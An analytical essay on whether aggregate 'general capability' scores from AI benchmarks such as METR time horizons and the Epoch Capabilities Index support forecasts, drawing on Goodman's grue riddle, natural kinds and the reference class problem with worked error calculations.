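# General Capability as a Category for Extrapolating AI Trends

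## What AI forecasters extrapolate, and from what

AI forecasters try to predict what AI systems will be able to do, and when. They often extrapolate by plotting past models' performance against their release dates and extending the line. The performance measure is often an aggregate score across many tasks, and readers tend to interpret its trend as progress in "general capability".

### Benchmarks and saturation

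The data come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. A model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. Terminal-Bench-Science, for example, has 70 scientific research tasks, which a model carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. A task counts as solved only if the work passes every check. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks AI models, ran this benchmark in October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 20%, and most of the models with freely downloadable weights scored under 10%. Scores this far apart make it easy to see which models are better.

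A benchmark rarely stays useful for long, because it saturates once the best models score so close to 100% that it no longer tells them apart. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out that a benchmark also can't separate weak models that all score 0%. It separates models only while they score somewhere in the middle, and successive models now pass through that range quickly. On 4 September 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a well-regarded test of scientific reasoning, from its ranking because models had saturated it. CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, was partly saturated at launch, when seven leading models solved 30 of the questions in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis therefore scores models only on the other 40, and GPT-6 Astra already gets 72% of those.

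A trend line through one benchmark covers only the short period in which scores were changing, and scores approach the maximum just when the trend becomes interesting. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* argues that nobody could forecast benchmark scores for the AIs of 2027, let alone 2035, because nobody had yet built tests hard enough to challenge them. Forecasters could predict scores near 100% on today's tests, but that would convey almost no information. They therefore try to join many short-lived tests into one long series, usually with a capability index, which gives each model a single number computed from its scores on many benchmarks.

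### The aggregates in use in late 2026

The simplest measure of general capability is a model's average score across a set of tests. Averages are comparable only between models that took the same tests, and they flatten out as those tests saturate. Replacing an easy test with a hard one lowers every model's average, even though no model has become worse.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is currently a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each category counting for 25%. When version 5 launched on 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points, although it came first on only three of the nine benchmarks and five other models led the other six.

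Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places models and benchmarks on one scale. A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that took several of them, and gives higher scores to models that do well on the hard ones. Epoch AI likens the index to an IQ test and set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, records how long they take, and finds the length at which a model's chance of success drops to one half. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are and, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns, does not mean that the AI works alone for two hours.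 *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

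These numbers differ in breadth more than their shared use suggests. The time horizon is based mainly on tasks from a few related fields, namely software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The ECI is much broader. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests, including chess puzzles, competition mathematics, creative writing and operating a desktop computer, with scores for 264 models. The list also includes METR's time horizons, so the two measures are not fully independent evidence when they agree about the pace of progress.

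Aggregating tests delays saturation but does not prevent it. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, and it has since added longer ones. Artificial Analysis deals with the problem by rebuilding its index, which went through versions 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 5 between January and October 2026, with 4.2 and 4.3 only three days apart. The top score fell from 73 to 50 in the move to version 4.0, as The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reported, so a trend line drawn through both scores would wrongly show AI in steep decline. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* records the date of every score it copies, because a change between versions may come from the tests as well as from the models.

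In June, Artificial Analysis still described its Intelligence Index as a measure for both assessing models and tracking AI progress. With version 5, the company launched a separate Progress Index, which tracks capability over time on one continuous scale. Separating the two seems sensible, because measuring a trend requires a fixed scale and the tests have to keep changing to rank the latest models well.

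### Three projections from one set of scores

A projection is an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. People use a capability index to make at least three kinds of projection: to tests a model has not taken (projection across tests), to later models (projection over time), and to work outside tests (projection to use). These are easy to confuse in conversation because they all start from the same number.

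Heron, a hypothetical model released this year, scores 80 on mathematics, 76 on science questions, 72 on coding, 68 on reading long documents and 64 on operating office software, for an average of 72. Last year's best model averaged 60 on the same five tests.

No one has yet given Heron a law exam. Earlier models' law scores always fell within three points of their five-test averages, so a forecaster predicts that Heron will score 72. Heron then scores 70, so projecting across tests has worked in this case.

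The average rose by 12 points in the past year, so the forecaster predicts that next year's model will reach 84. It reaches only 75, because most of Heron's improvement came from a new training method that its developer could introduce only once. The new model scores 74 on the law exam, almost exactly what its five-test average implies. The forecast over time misses by nine points even though scores on the different tests are as closely related as before.

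An insurance firm has put Heron on its claims desk, expecting it to settle about 72% of claims correctly, but it settles only 30% correctly. Claims arrive with pages missing, somebody has to phone the customer, and several of the firm's rules exist only in the memory of two senior clerks. All six tests give the model everything it needs to answer. Their agreement is therefore good evidence about tasks of that kind, but very weak evidence about a job where some of the information is missing.

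Some of the three inferences can hold while others fail, because they depend on different facts. Projecting from one test to another requires that models that are good at one thing are also good at others. Projecting over time requires that whatever drove past improvement continues at a similar rate, and strong correlations between tests are compatible with any rate, including zero. Projecting from tests to practical use requires that the work resembles the tests in the ways that matter for success.

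In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index for AI services that adjusts for model quality, as estimated from benchmark scores. Adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Zhu then removed the benchmarks flagged for contamination, meaning that test questions had leaked into training data. The ranking of the models hardly changed (its agreement with the old ranking was 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match), but the yearly rate changed by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the original figure. Removing tests can change the distances between models without changing their order, and the rate of any trend built on benchmark scores depends on those distances.

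*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections with actual use, setting time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores against what OpenAI and Google reported about AI on their own internal research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison relies on two inferences, from the ECI to METR's tasks and from METR's tasks to company work, and the ratios alone do not show which one failed. However, gaps that large are hard to attribute to noise.

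Projection across tests is not always the safer kind, either. Heron's law exam resembled the five tests before it, but METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models that kept up the exponential trend on automatically checkable work did much worse on these tasks. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

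### Stating the question

A category is projectible when finding a property in some of its members gives good reason to expect it in others. Whether general capability is projectible can only be answered for a specific target, because a measure that predicts one quantity well may not predict another. The test is how accurately a particular combination of certain models' benchmark scores predicts a quantity that nobody has yet observed, and whether it does so better than something simpler, such as the most similar single test. That quantity might be a current model's score on an unfamiliar physics benchmark, the ECI of the best model in December 2027, or the share of claims that a model settles correctly at one insurer.

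The standard test of these projections is held-out prediction, in which researchers fit a model to some of the data and check how well it predicts the rest. To check projection across tests, they leave one benchmark out of the index and predict its scores from the others. To check projection over time, they leave out some of the AI models, ideally the latest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did something close to this when it fitted several candidate curves to four capability measures and compared how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which the report attributed to reasoning models, language models trained to work through long intermediate steps before they answer. Artificial Analysis also uses the term "held-out", but for test questions it keeps private so that developers cannot train on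 them. This guards against cheating but doesn't test whether the scores predict anything else. Projections to real-world use are the hardest of the three kinds to check with held-out prediction, because firms seldom score their work as a benchmark does.

### Who relies on the aggregate

Forecasters rely most openly on general capability as a category. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's time-horizon measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes making such a forecast. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019, a little under two doublings a year, implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised the median guess to 24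 hours because progress might recently have sped up. By early March, Cotra thought this guess was much too conservative.

That forecast stays on METR's own scale, but others go further. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that the horizon is growing tenfold a year and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. It still argues that the current rate suggests a median of about three years to artificial general intelligence, a machine that can do most of what a skilled person can. This argument projects the trend forward in time and then extends it well beyond the software tasks that METR measured. Evidence that the trend will continue on those tasks does not support extending it to others.

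Buyers choosing a model this week can ignore next year's trend, but they need today's scores to carry over to a particular job. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* notes that developers and corporate customers watch the company's rankings closely, and Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* offers visitors a tool that recommends a model to suit their priorities. Artificial Analysis cautions that its index "may not apply directly to every use case", but says it is confident that no other metric is a more useful summary for comparing models.

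Public bodies also use these measures. According to foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, METR's chart is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research on AI capabilities and risks. METR also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office and belongs to a consortium run by the US standards agency NIST, but neither tie means that any regulation depends on the time horizon.

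AI companies use aggregates in their safety work. The reference notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* report that Anthropic used an ECI-type index when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under its safety policy. Other companies have acted on the trend with less care about what it measures. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that chief executives have radically changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, and adds that METR's chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace. METR agrees, explaining that an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire or freelancer with no background in the project could do in eight hours, on tasks much cleaner than most paid work. It also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

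## What makes a category fit for induction

The same observations can always be described in several ways, and a forecast extends only one of those descriptions. "AI models keep getting more capable" is one description of the past few years, but others fit the record about as well and lead to different expectations. Philosophers have argued for about seventy years over which descriptions it is reasonable to extend to new cases, and most of the tests that general capability has to pass come from their answers.

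### Green and grue

Only some generalisations gain support from their instances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* illustrates this with two inferences. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is a reason to think that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to think that every man there is. The two inferences have the same grammatical form, so form cannot explain the difference.

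The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) how hard it is to say what makes a category fit for induction. Suppose a gemologist has examined many emeralds before some date *t*, say the first day of 2030, and found them all green. These observations seem to support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. Goodman then defines a thing as "grue" if somebody examined it before *t* and it is green, or if nobody examined it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald the gemologist has examined is therefore grue as well as green. If support depends only on observed instances, "all emeralds are grue" has exactly as much support as "all emeralds are green". Yet the two hypotheses predict different colours for the first emerald that anyone examines after *t*, blue under the first and green under the second. Neither requires a stone to change colour, because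 they differ only about stones that nobody examined before *t*.

Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" as artificial merely because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a companion word, "bleen", for things that were examined before *t* and are blue, or were not examined before *t* and are green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define "green" as "examined before *t* and grue, or not examined before *t* and bleen", so their definition of "green" would mention the date. The two languages are exactly symmetrical, and no rule about grammar or definitions favours ours.

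Trend lines have the same problem. Suppose one curve rises exponentially through past capability scores, and another matches it until December 2027 and then goes flat. Both fit every score published so far equally well, and more scores from before December 2027 can't distinguish them.

### Entrenchment and its weakness

Goodman's own solution is based on which words people have used in past projections. They have used "green", and other words for the same class of things, a great many times, and "grue" hardly ever. Goodman called this history of use entrenchment. When two hypotheses have the same evidence behind them and conflict, the one with the better entrenched words overrides the other. In Goodman's exact sense, a hypothesis is projectible if it has supporting instances, has no known counterexample, still has unexamined cases, and every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden.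 If two conflicting hypotheses meet the first three conditions and neither has the better entrenched words, neither is projectible.

Goodman's theory describes which words people project, but gives no reason why predictions made with those words should come true. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, points out that the theory leaves open that our entrenched words might reflect an accident of history. Kahane, in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, also concludes that the theory fails to solve the riddle. Entrenchment seems especially weak support for general capability. Words like "able" and "clever" are very well entrenched, but people built up that record by predicting other people, who have similar brains and broadly similar childhoods, and the dispute is over whether the record carries over to language models.

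Sometimes what we know about a case makes the odd word the better one to project. *Goodman's Paradox*, a dissertation on the riddle, describes imaginary situations in which it is reasonable to project "grue" and unreasonable to project "green". Suppose a dealer sells only green glass beads until New Year and only blue ones afterwards. A customer who knows this should expect the next bead after New Year to be blue, however many green ones came before. Similarly, a forecaster who knows that a one-off training method produced last year's gains should expect progress to slow, even though past scores show no slowdown. Both predictions rest on knowledge of what produced the observations.

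### Similarity, clusters and causes

In the essay "Natural Kinds" (1969), W. V. Quine, another American philosopher, tried to explain why our inherited categories work as well as they do. He called our sense of which things are alike "one of man's animal endowments" (quoted in *Evolution Quotes*, 2012). Animals that grouped things in ways that led to good predictions tended to survive, so natural selection shaped this sense to fit the regularities that mattered to them. Quine thought the inborn standard of similarity should be open to revision. As people and sciences mature, they replace it with one that their theories supply.

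This gives some reason to trust the category "green", since our ancestors had long practice with fruit and leaves, but little reason to trust our first impression of which tasks are alike for a language model. Two tasks that feel equally hard to a person may have nothing else in common.

Later accounts put more weight on what holds a category together. Richard Boyd, a philosopher of science, argued that the members of a kind share a cluster of properties that some causal mechanism keeps together, and that the kind needs no single defining essence. Robins share a size, a song, a diet and a way of building nests, although no one of these traits makes a bird a robin. Common descent and interbreeding keep the traits together, so a biologist who has studied fifty robins can predict a good deal about the next one. The mechanism also limits how far the prediction reaches. Species evolve, and the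 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* notes how difficult it is to say when a new one has branched off from its ancestor. AI models change far faster than birds do, so properties that occur together in one generation of models may not occur together in the next.

Muhammad Ali Khalidi describes how scientists revise their categories until the members share properties that are projectible and help explain other facts. Khalidi later called kinds "nodes in causal networks", a phrase that Reynolds (2026) takes up in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*. A kind has a few core properties that cause many others, so anyone who finds the core properties can expect the rest. On this view, general capability would be a good category if some feature of how developers build models raised many different abilities together. A high average across abilities is not enough, because unrelated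 causes can also produce one.

According to Hacking (2007), in *Natural Kinds*, Goodman held only that some kinds are relevant "for this or that purpose". A buyer comparing two models and a forecaster predicting ten years ahead may therefore both be right to use different categories.

### Jade

Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures, though people once thought it was one. The philosopher of mind Jaegwon Kim used jade in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992) to show how an accepted term can fail as a basis for induction. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green. The generalisation "jade is green" seems secure. Then somebody rechecks the records and finds that every piece was jadeite. There is still excellent evidence that jadeite is green, but none about the colour of nephrite. The size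 of the sample doesn't help, because it contains only one of the two minerals.

Kim also argues that something must be wrong with projecting over such mixed categories. Every emerald belongs to the category "emerald or swan". If green emeralds could confirm that everything in this category is green, they would also confirm that all swans are green, because the first claim entails the second. It would then be far too easy to find evidence for anything. (The swans are an illustration; Kim uses letters.)

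Kim argues that any category can be split in words, but that the split matters only when the two parts lack the similarity needed to infer from one to the other. For minerals, the relevant similarity is in microstructure, which determines properties such as colour. One might object that "emeralds are green" is also a pair of claims, one about African emeralds and one about non-African emeralds, so stones from Africa would be no evidence about the others. But African emeralds have the same microstructure as other emeralds, while jadeite and nephrite have different microstructures.

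Benchmark results may be a sample of this kind. Nearly all of them come from tasks that give the model everything it needs, state the goal clearly and end with a score. If models do these tasks by means that also work when information is missing, then the differences between a benchmark task and a day at the insurer's claims desk matter no more for induction than those between African and Brazilian emeralds. But if handling missing information depends on something else, the thousands of scores cover only one of two kinds of task, like a sample of jade that is all jadeite. Adding more benchmarks of the same type wouldn't show which possibility is true.

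Kim then applied the argument to minds. Suppose we have evidence that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. If an entirely different physical mechanism produced pain in Martians, that evidence would give us no reason to expect the same of them. Kim concluded that if many different mechanisms can realise the same mental state, that state is unfit to be a scientific kind. This conclusion would undermine a widespread assumption in cognitive science, and McClamrock argues against Kim's conclusion in *Emergence Unscathed*.

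Whether a category is fit for induction seems to depend on the property being inferred. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch both keep time well enough for everyday use, but they work by different mechanisms, so someone who learns that the pendulum clock runs slow in warm weather learns nothing about the watch. Similarly, two models with equal scores could have similar success on ordinary tasks but fail in quite different ways.

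### Categories that change the things they sort

Ian Hacking argued that people in some categories may change their behaviour when they learn how experts have classified them, until the experts' description no longer fits and needs revising. He called this a looping effect. It doesn't occur with jadeite, which stays the same whatever geologists call it.

Benchmarks can set off a similar loop, mainly through developers, who see which scores customers and journalists care about and choose training data and methods to raise them. Training on one style of benchmark question can weaken a score's connection to other abilities, even if no test questions leak. Similarly, a high score on a vocabulary test is a good sign that a pupil has read widely, unless the school has handed out the word list. Pupils who study the list learn more of the words, and their scores accurately reflect that, but the scores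 no longer indicate wide reading.

The loop can also work in the other direction, making general capability a more unified category because people decided to measure it. A developer who wants to rank higher on a broad index has a reason to train the model on every type of task in it. Abilities that used to vary separately will then rise together, and the index will better predict scores on the kinds of task it includes. That unity would last only as long as developers kept aiming at the same mixture of tasks, and it might not extend to tasks outside the mixture.

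Models trained towards benchmarks therefore do resemble Hacking's cases in the respect that matters for forecasting, because how people use a score partly determines how it relates to everything else. A forecaster can't treat a relation found in 2024 as fixed, and has to check whether developers have since changed what they optimise.

### Three rivals to "getting better"

Three predicates fit most of the benchmark record so far: models improve at everything, only at tasks whose answers a program can check, or only at tasks that resemble their training data. These are less contrived than "grue" because each has a plausible cause. Larger training runs might make a model better at whatever anyone asks of it. Developers can automatically reward a model for each correct answer to a mathematics problem, which gives it practically unlimited practice, but they can't do this as easily for a eulogy.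 A system that learns from examples should do best on tasks similar to those examples.

| New task | Improves at everything | Improves only at checkable tasks | Improves only at tasks like the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year's competition mathematics problems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A newly invented puzzle that a program can score | Yes | Yes | No |
| An ordinary letter of complaint | Yes | No | Yes |
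| An odd insurance claim under a firm's unwritten rules | Yes | No | No |

All three predict progress on the mathematics problems, so success there is not evidence for any one over the others. Tests in the middle two rows distinguish checkability from resemblance, but only the last row distinguishes both from general improvement. Benchmarks cluster in the top row because their makers want cheap automatic scoring and often start from existing exams or published problems. A hundred such tests look very broad but may still provide almost no evidence for choosing between these predicates.

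METR's finding that models did much worse on tasks calling for judgment counts against the claim that they improve at everything at the same pace, but it doesn't show which narrower category is right. For example, the design of a new AI evaluation is hard to check automatically and probably also unlike most of what a model saw in training, so either trait could explain poor performance.

Neither of the narrower predicates has a fixed boundary. A developer who trains a second model to grade essays has made essays partly checkable, so improvement may spread to them next year. Resemblance to the training data is even less fixed. A sceptic can nearly always find something similar in the data after a model succeeds at a task, and a difference after it fails. Resemblance is useful for forecasting only if somebody decides how to measure it before the scores come in.

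AI is probably improving at least somewhat on all tasks, and faster on those that are checkable or familiar. If so, general capability would predict the direction of change on a new task fairly well, but its speed poorly.

### Regularities that people cannot see

All three predicates use human descriptions of tasks, and a neural network may not divide the world into the same categories. Buckner's evidence comes from image recognition. In one well-known case, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people saw no difference, and a network labelled the result a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers also found that an image altered to mislead one network often led others to the same wrong answer. This is hard to explain if, as many had assumed, such a network had learned meaningless noise in its particular training set.

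In experiments Buckner describes, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found that networks trained only on altered images classified new natural photographs well. When the researchers removed the features that people can't recognise from the training images, the networks became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photographs. Those features therefore carried information about what was in the picture. Buckner concludes that predicates no human would call natural may be projectible. Quine's appeal to evolution gives us a reason to trust the similarities we notice, but not to think that others are useless.

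"Law" and "mathematics" are divisions of a human curriculum, and a model's strengths may group along lines for which we have no names. A capability index, as a statistical composite, could then predict scores better than any category a person would think of, and it would matter little that the index corresponds to no recognisable ability. But Buckner also warns about artefacts such as lens flare, which can help in prediction although it comes from the camera and not the scene. An index might likewise predict well because its tests share a format and scoring style, and then fail when someone measures performance another way.

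### Asking about one inference at a time

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies Goodman's riddle to AI evaluation. Reynolds argues that only a particular inference, from a given result to specific unobserved cases under stated conditions, can be projectible, and never a benchmark or system in itself. For example, a score on legal questions may be a strong reason to expect similar scores on further questions written to the same template, but a weak reason to expect good memos at a law firm.

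Reynolds also declines to grade inferences on a single scale of projectibility, because one number would hide important differences. He instead classifies each claim as supported, defeated or unresolved under a standard of evidence declared in advance. Passing tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning is consistent with general capability, but also with narrower hypotheses in which success depends on short tasks, familiar interfaces or the absence of other people. Tests in more subjects don't distinguish these hypotheses unless they vary the suspected condition.

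Arguments from benchmarks to real use usually have several steps. Reynolds's main claim in the paper is that two inferences can each be warranted even when the inference that joins them is not. To check the joining inference, Reynolds records the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period on each side of it. Any mismatch between the two sides needs its own evidence.

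Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a product that searches for its own sources. Both findings could be true even if one in five of the reviewed memos were seriously defective. The product might overlook a controlling case on 20% of requests, leaving no trace in the memo that a reviewer could notice. Neither finding would reveal this, because the benchmark didn't test search and the review study counted only invented citations. In a similar real case, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases, but Magesh and colleagues, whose 2025 evaluation Reynolds cites, found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries to two leading products.

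A chain can fail even when all five descriptions match. Suppose two systems each write 100 memos, and the one with the higher benchmark score produces 10 defective drafts while the other produces 40. Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%. Applying that rate to each system gives a forecast of one defective memo from the high scorer and four from the low scorer. But if the low scorer's defects are all invented citations, which reviewers always catch, and the high scorer's are all omitted authorities, which reviewers catch only half the time, the high scorer ends up with five defective memos and the low scorer with none. (Reynolds describes this pattern of errors; the counts for each system are added here to show its effect.) The combined forecast ranks the systems in the wrong order even though both studies' measurements were correct.

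In symbols, let B be the benchmark score, D the state of the draft and Z the state of the finished memo. The forecast needs

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. The review study supplies only P(Z | D). That can stand in for P(Z | D, B) if the benchmark score adds no information about the review once the state of the draft is known. In the example it adds a great deal, because it is a clue to which type of error the draft contains.

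A firm can avoid the long chain by testing its own finished work. Reynolds illustrates such a study with invented results and a 3% tolerance for defective memos. On 200 requests about termination clauses, one defective memo survives review. The upper bound on the defect rate is 2.35%, below the tolerance, which supports that use. On 200 requests about reasonable notice, 18 survive. The lower bound is 5.90%, above the tolerance, which defeats that use. Grouping both as "employment law" would have hidden the difference. Even good results couldn't vindicate the benchmark, because the study covers one system with one benchmark score, and a constant can't predict which requests will go wrong. Finding out whether scores predict defects would require testing several systems on the same requests.

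### What a score is for, and what an average hides

Reynolds distinguishes four roles for a score, each of which needs its own evidence. Suppose an invented model, Heron, averages 72 on five tests. As a description, the 72 summarizes Heron's results on those tests, and anyone can verify it by checking the scoring and arithmetic. As a measure, it is supposed to represent an underlying capability, which requires evidence about what the tests draw on and how their scores relate to one another and to other things. As a predictor, it has to forecast results that were not used to construct it. As an input to a decision, it must also be relevant to the decision-maker's costs and alternatives.

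A category that works for one purpose may not work for another. A strong correlation among tests, for example, supports a description of the models in the sample but doesn't establish that later models will show the same correlation. Jung and colleagues (2026), whom Reynolds cites, gave language models questionnaires that psychologists use on people. The questionnaires were moderately reliable, but ranking the models by their answers gave a different order from ranking them by their behaviour on matched tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

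An average also discards information that a later inference may need. Reynolds constructs three cases, each with 100 test items that a model attempts under normal conditions and again under altered ones, with scores between 0 and 1:

- In state A, no item's score changes.
- In state B, 50 items improve by 0.20 and 50 get worse by 0.20.
- In state C, no item's score changes, but ten items carry an expected loss of 0.80 on the outcome that matters, under both conditions.

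The average change is zero in all three states. The average absolute change is 0.20 for state B and zero for A and C, so it reveals the instability in B. It doesn't distinguish A from C, because a serious failure that repeats every time involves no change. Identifying C requires measuring the losses themselves. Someone who receives only the average can't recover any of this, and a report of a stable score would badly mislead a user whose work falls among the ten bad items.

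State B, at least, has a counterpart in real data. Zhang and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Reynolds calculated from their data that the median net change across 32 pairings of models and benchmarks was 0.0068, while the median size of the changes to individual items was 0.0678, about ten times as large. The pairings share questions and related models, so they are much weaker evidence than 32 independent confirmations would be. They still show that an average can barely change while individual items change considerably.

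### Whether this adds anything to validity theory

Specialists in educational testing may find much of this familiar. Michael Kane's theory of validity, which Reynolds builds on, already holds that validity belongs to a proposed interpretation and use of a score, and that the proposal is a series of inferences that each need support. A complete argument of Kane's type would list and defend the assumptions needed to connect each inference to the next. The principle that inferences can be warranted separately but not in combination would then be a reminder to do properly what Kane already asks for.

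Reynolds concedes that the principle fills no gap in Kane's theory, but replies that Kane's rule, that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, assumes that the inferences form a chain. Inferences about AI often come from separate parties who never planned a joint argument. For example, a developer publishes benchmark scores, a customer measures its own workflow, and someone else later puts the results together because both mention "legal reasoning". Reynolds's audit provides a routine for determining whether the results connect at all, which has to be done before anyone looks for the weakest link.

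The reply seems right, and it makes the contribution practical. The routine's usefulness is still unknown, since the worked legal results are invented and Reynolds calls for studies comparing evaluators' decisions with and without an audit. The routine also leaves some room for evasion, because an evaluator whose broad claim fails can narrow it until it passes. Declaring the claim before seeing the results limits this, as it does for a sceptic who stretches what counts as resemblance.

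## Which reference class an AI forecast should use

A narrower claim is easier to defend, but it leaves fewer past cases to forecast from. Suppose a forecaster wants to predict how many points a company's next model will gain on a capability index. They could average the past gains of all leading models, only reasoning models, or only that company's models, and would probably get three different answers. A forecast's reference class is the group of past cases from which it takes its rate or trend, and philosophers have looked for a rule for choosing one since the nineteenth century.

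### One case, many classes

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) illustrates the difficulty of choosing a reference class with a life insurer estimating the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. The insurer can't measure that chance directly, because Alice will either die or survive. It can only measure the death rate in a group to which she belongs. That group could be people who share her age and blood pressure, or people who also share her weight, job, marital status and vaccination history. Different groups have different death rates, and a group that matched Alice in every respect would contain only Alice.

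The English logician John Venn thought the choice of reference class was easy when natural kinds mark off the classes, and fairly arbitrary when they don't. To estimate the risk that a house will burn down, an insurer could count all buildings, only dwellings, or only houses with stoves. In a harder case that Venn invented, a stay in Madeira harms nine in ten English visitors but benefits nine in ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith, who is English and has tuberculosis, is deciding whether to go. Both statistics could be true even if nearly all English people with tuberculosis died in Madeira, or if nearly all of them recovered, so he would need figures for that combined group.

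Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This works reasonably well when each class is a subset of the next, as 65-year-old women are a subset of women. It doesn't help in John Smith's case, because his two classes only partly overlap and nobody has figures for people in both. The advice also doesn't specify how many cases a statistic needs to be reliable.

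In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argued that every informative theory of probability has a reference class problem, including theories that treat probability as a degree of belief. Philosophers had often thought the problem affected only frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. A theory can avoid it by placing almost no constraints on people's beliefs, but then it gives them no guidance. Hájek proposed that probability is always conditional on some description. John Smith can then have one probability of recovery given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, without contradiction. Hájek conceded that this doesn't tell Smith which probability to act on.

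Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, takes a similar view. When doctors told Angelina Jolie that her risk of breast cancer was 87%, they had described her as a woman with a particular genetic mutation and, presumably, looked up the rate for such women. Höltgen judges such numbers by calibration. Predictions for a set of events are calibrated if they add up to the number of events that happen, so ten forecasts of 70% are calibrated if seven come true. Because calibration is a property of many forecasts together, it can't be used to check a forecaster who makes only one.

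### Bias against noise

Whether a class is too broad or too narrow depends on two kinds of error. Bias is the distance between the true average of the class and the quantity to forecast. The standard error is the typical distance between that true average and an estimate from a limited number of cases. They combine into a root mean square error:

total error = √(bias² + standard error²)

Suppose the forecaster averages the gains of all leading models. Older models improved at a different pace, which biases the forecast by 3 points, but there are many cases, so the standard error is only 1 point. The total error is √(9 + 1), or about 3.2 points. Averaging just the reasoning models removes the bias, but there are only five of them, so the standard error, and therefore the total error, is 4 points. The broad class gives the better forecast despite its bias.

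The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent cases:

| Independent cases in the narrow class | Error of the narrow class | Error of the broad class |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 3.2 |

With eight cases, the narrow class has the same total error as the broad one, and by ten cases it has less. This gives Reichenbach's word "reliable" a definite meaning: the statistics are reliable enough once the narrow class has the smaller total error.

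The forecaster can also combine the two averages. If their errors are unrelated, weighting the broad average at 62% and the narrow one at 38% reduces the error to about 2.5 points, which is better than either class alone with five cases. The best weights depend on the bias, which forecasters rarely know. They can estimate it from the gap between the two averages, but with five narrow cases that estimate is uncertain by about 4 points.

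### Why ten models may count as two

The table assumes that cases are independent, but models from one company are not. They often share training data, methods and engineers, and some start from the same base model. If the company finds a better way to clean its data, all its later models benefit, and their gains depart from the long-run average in the same direction. Counting these gains as separate confirmations overstates the evidence.

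The effect is large. If each pair of cases has correlation ρ, the squared standard error of an average over n cases is

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where σ² is the variance of a single case. In the example, five independent cases gave a standard error of 4, so σ² is 80. Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 give a standard error of 6.6 instead of 2.8, about what fewer than two independent models would give. More models from the same family barely help, because the error never falls below 6.3. With any correlation above one eighth, the narrow class can't beat the broad one however many models the company releases.

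Models in the broad class aren't independent either, since companies copy one another's methods and buy similar chips, so a standard error of 1 may be far too small. Shared ancestry does help in forecasting the same family's next release, as long as the company doesn't change its methods.

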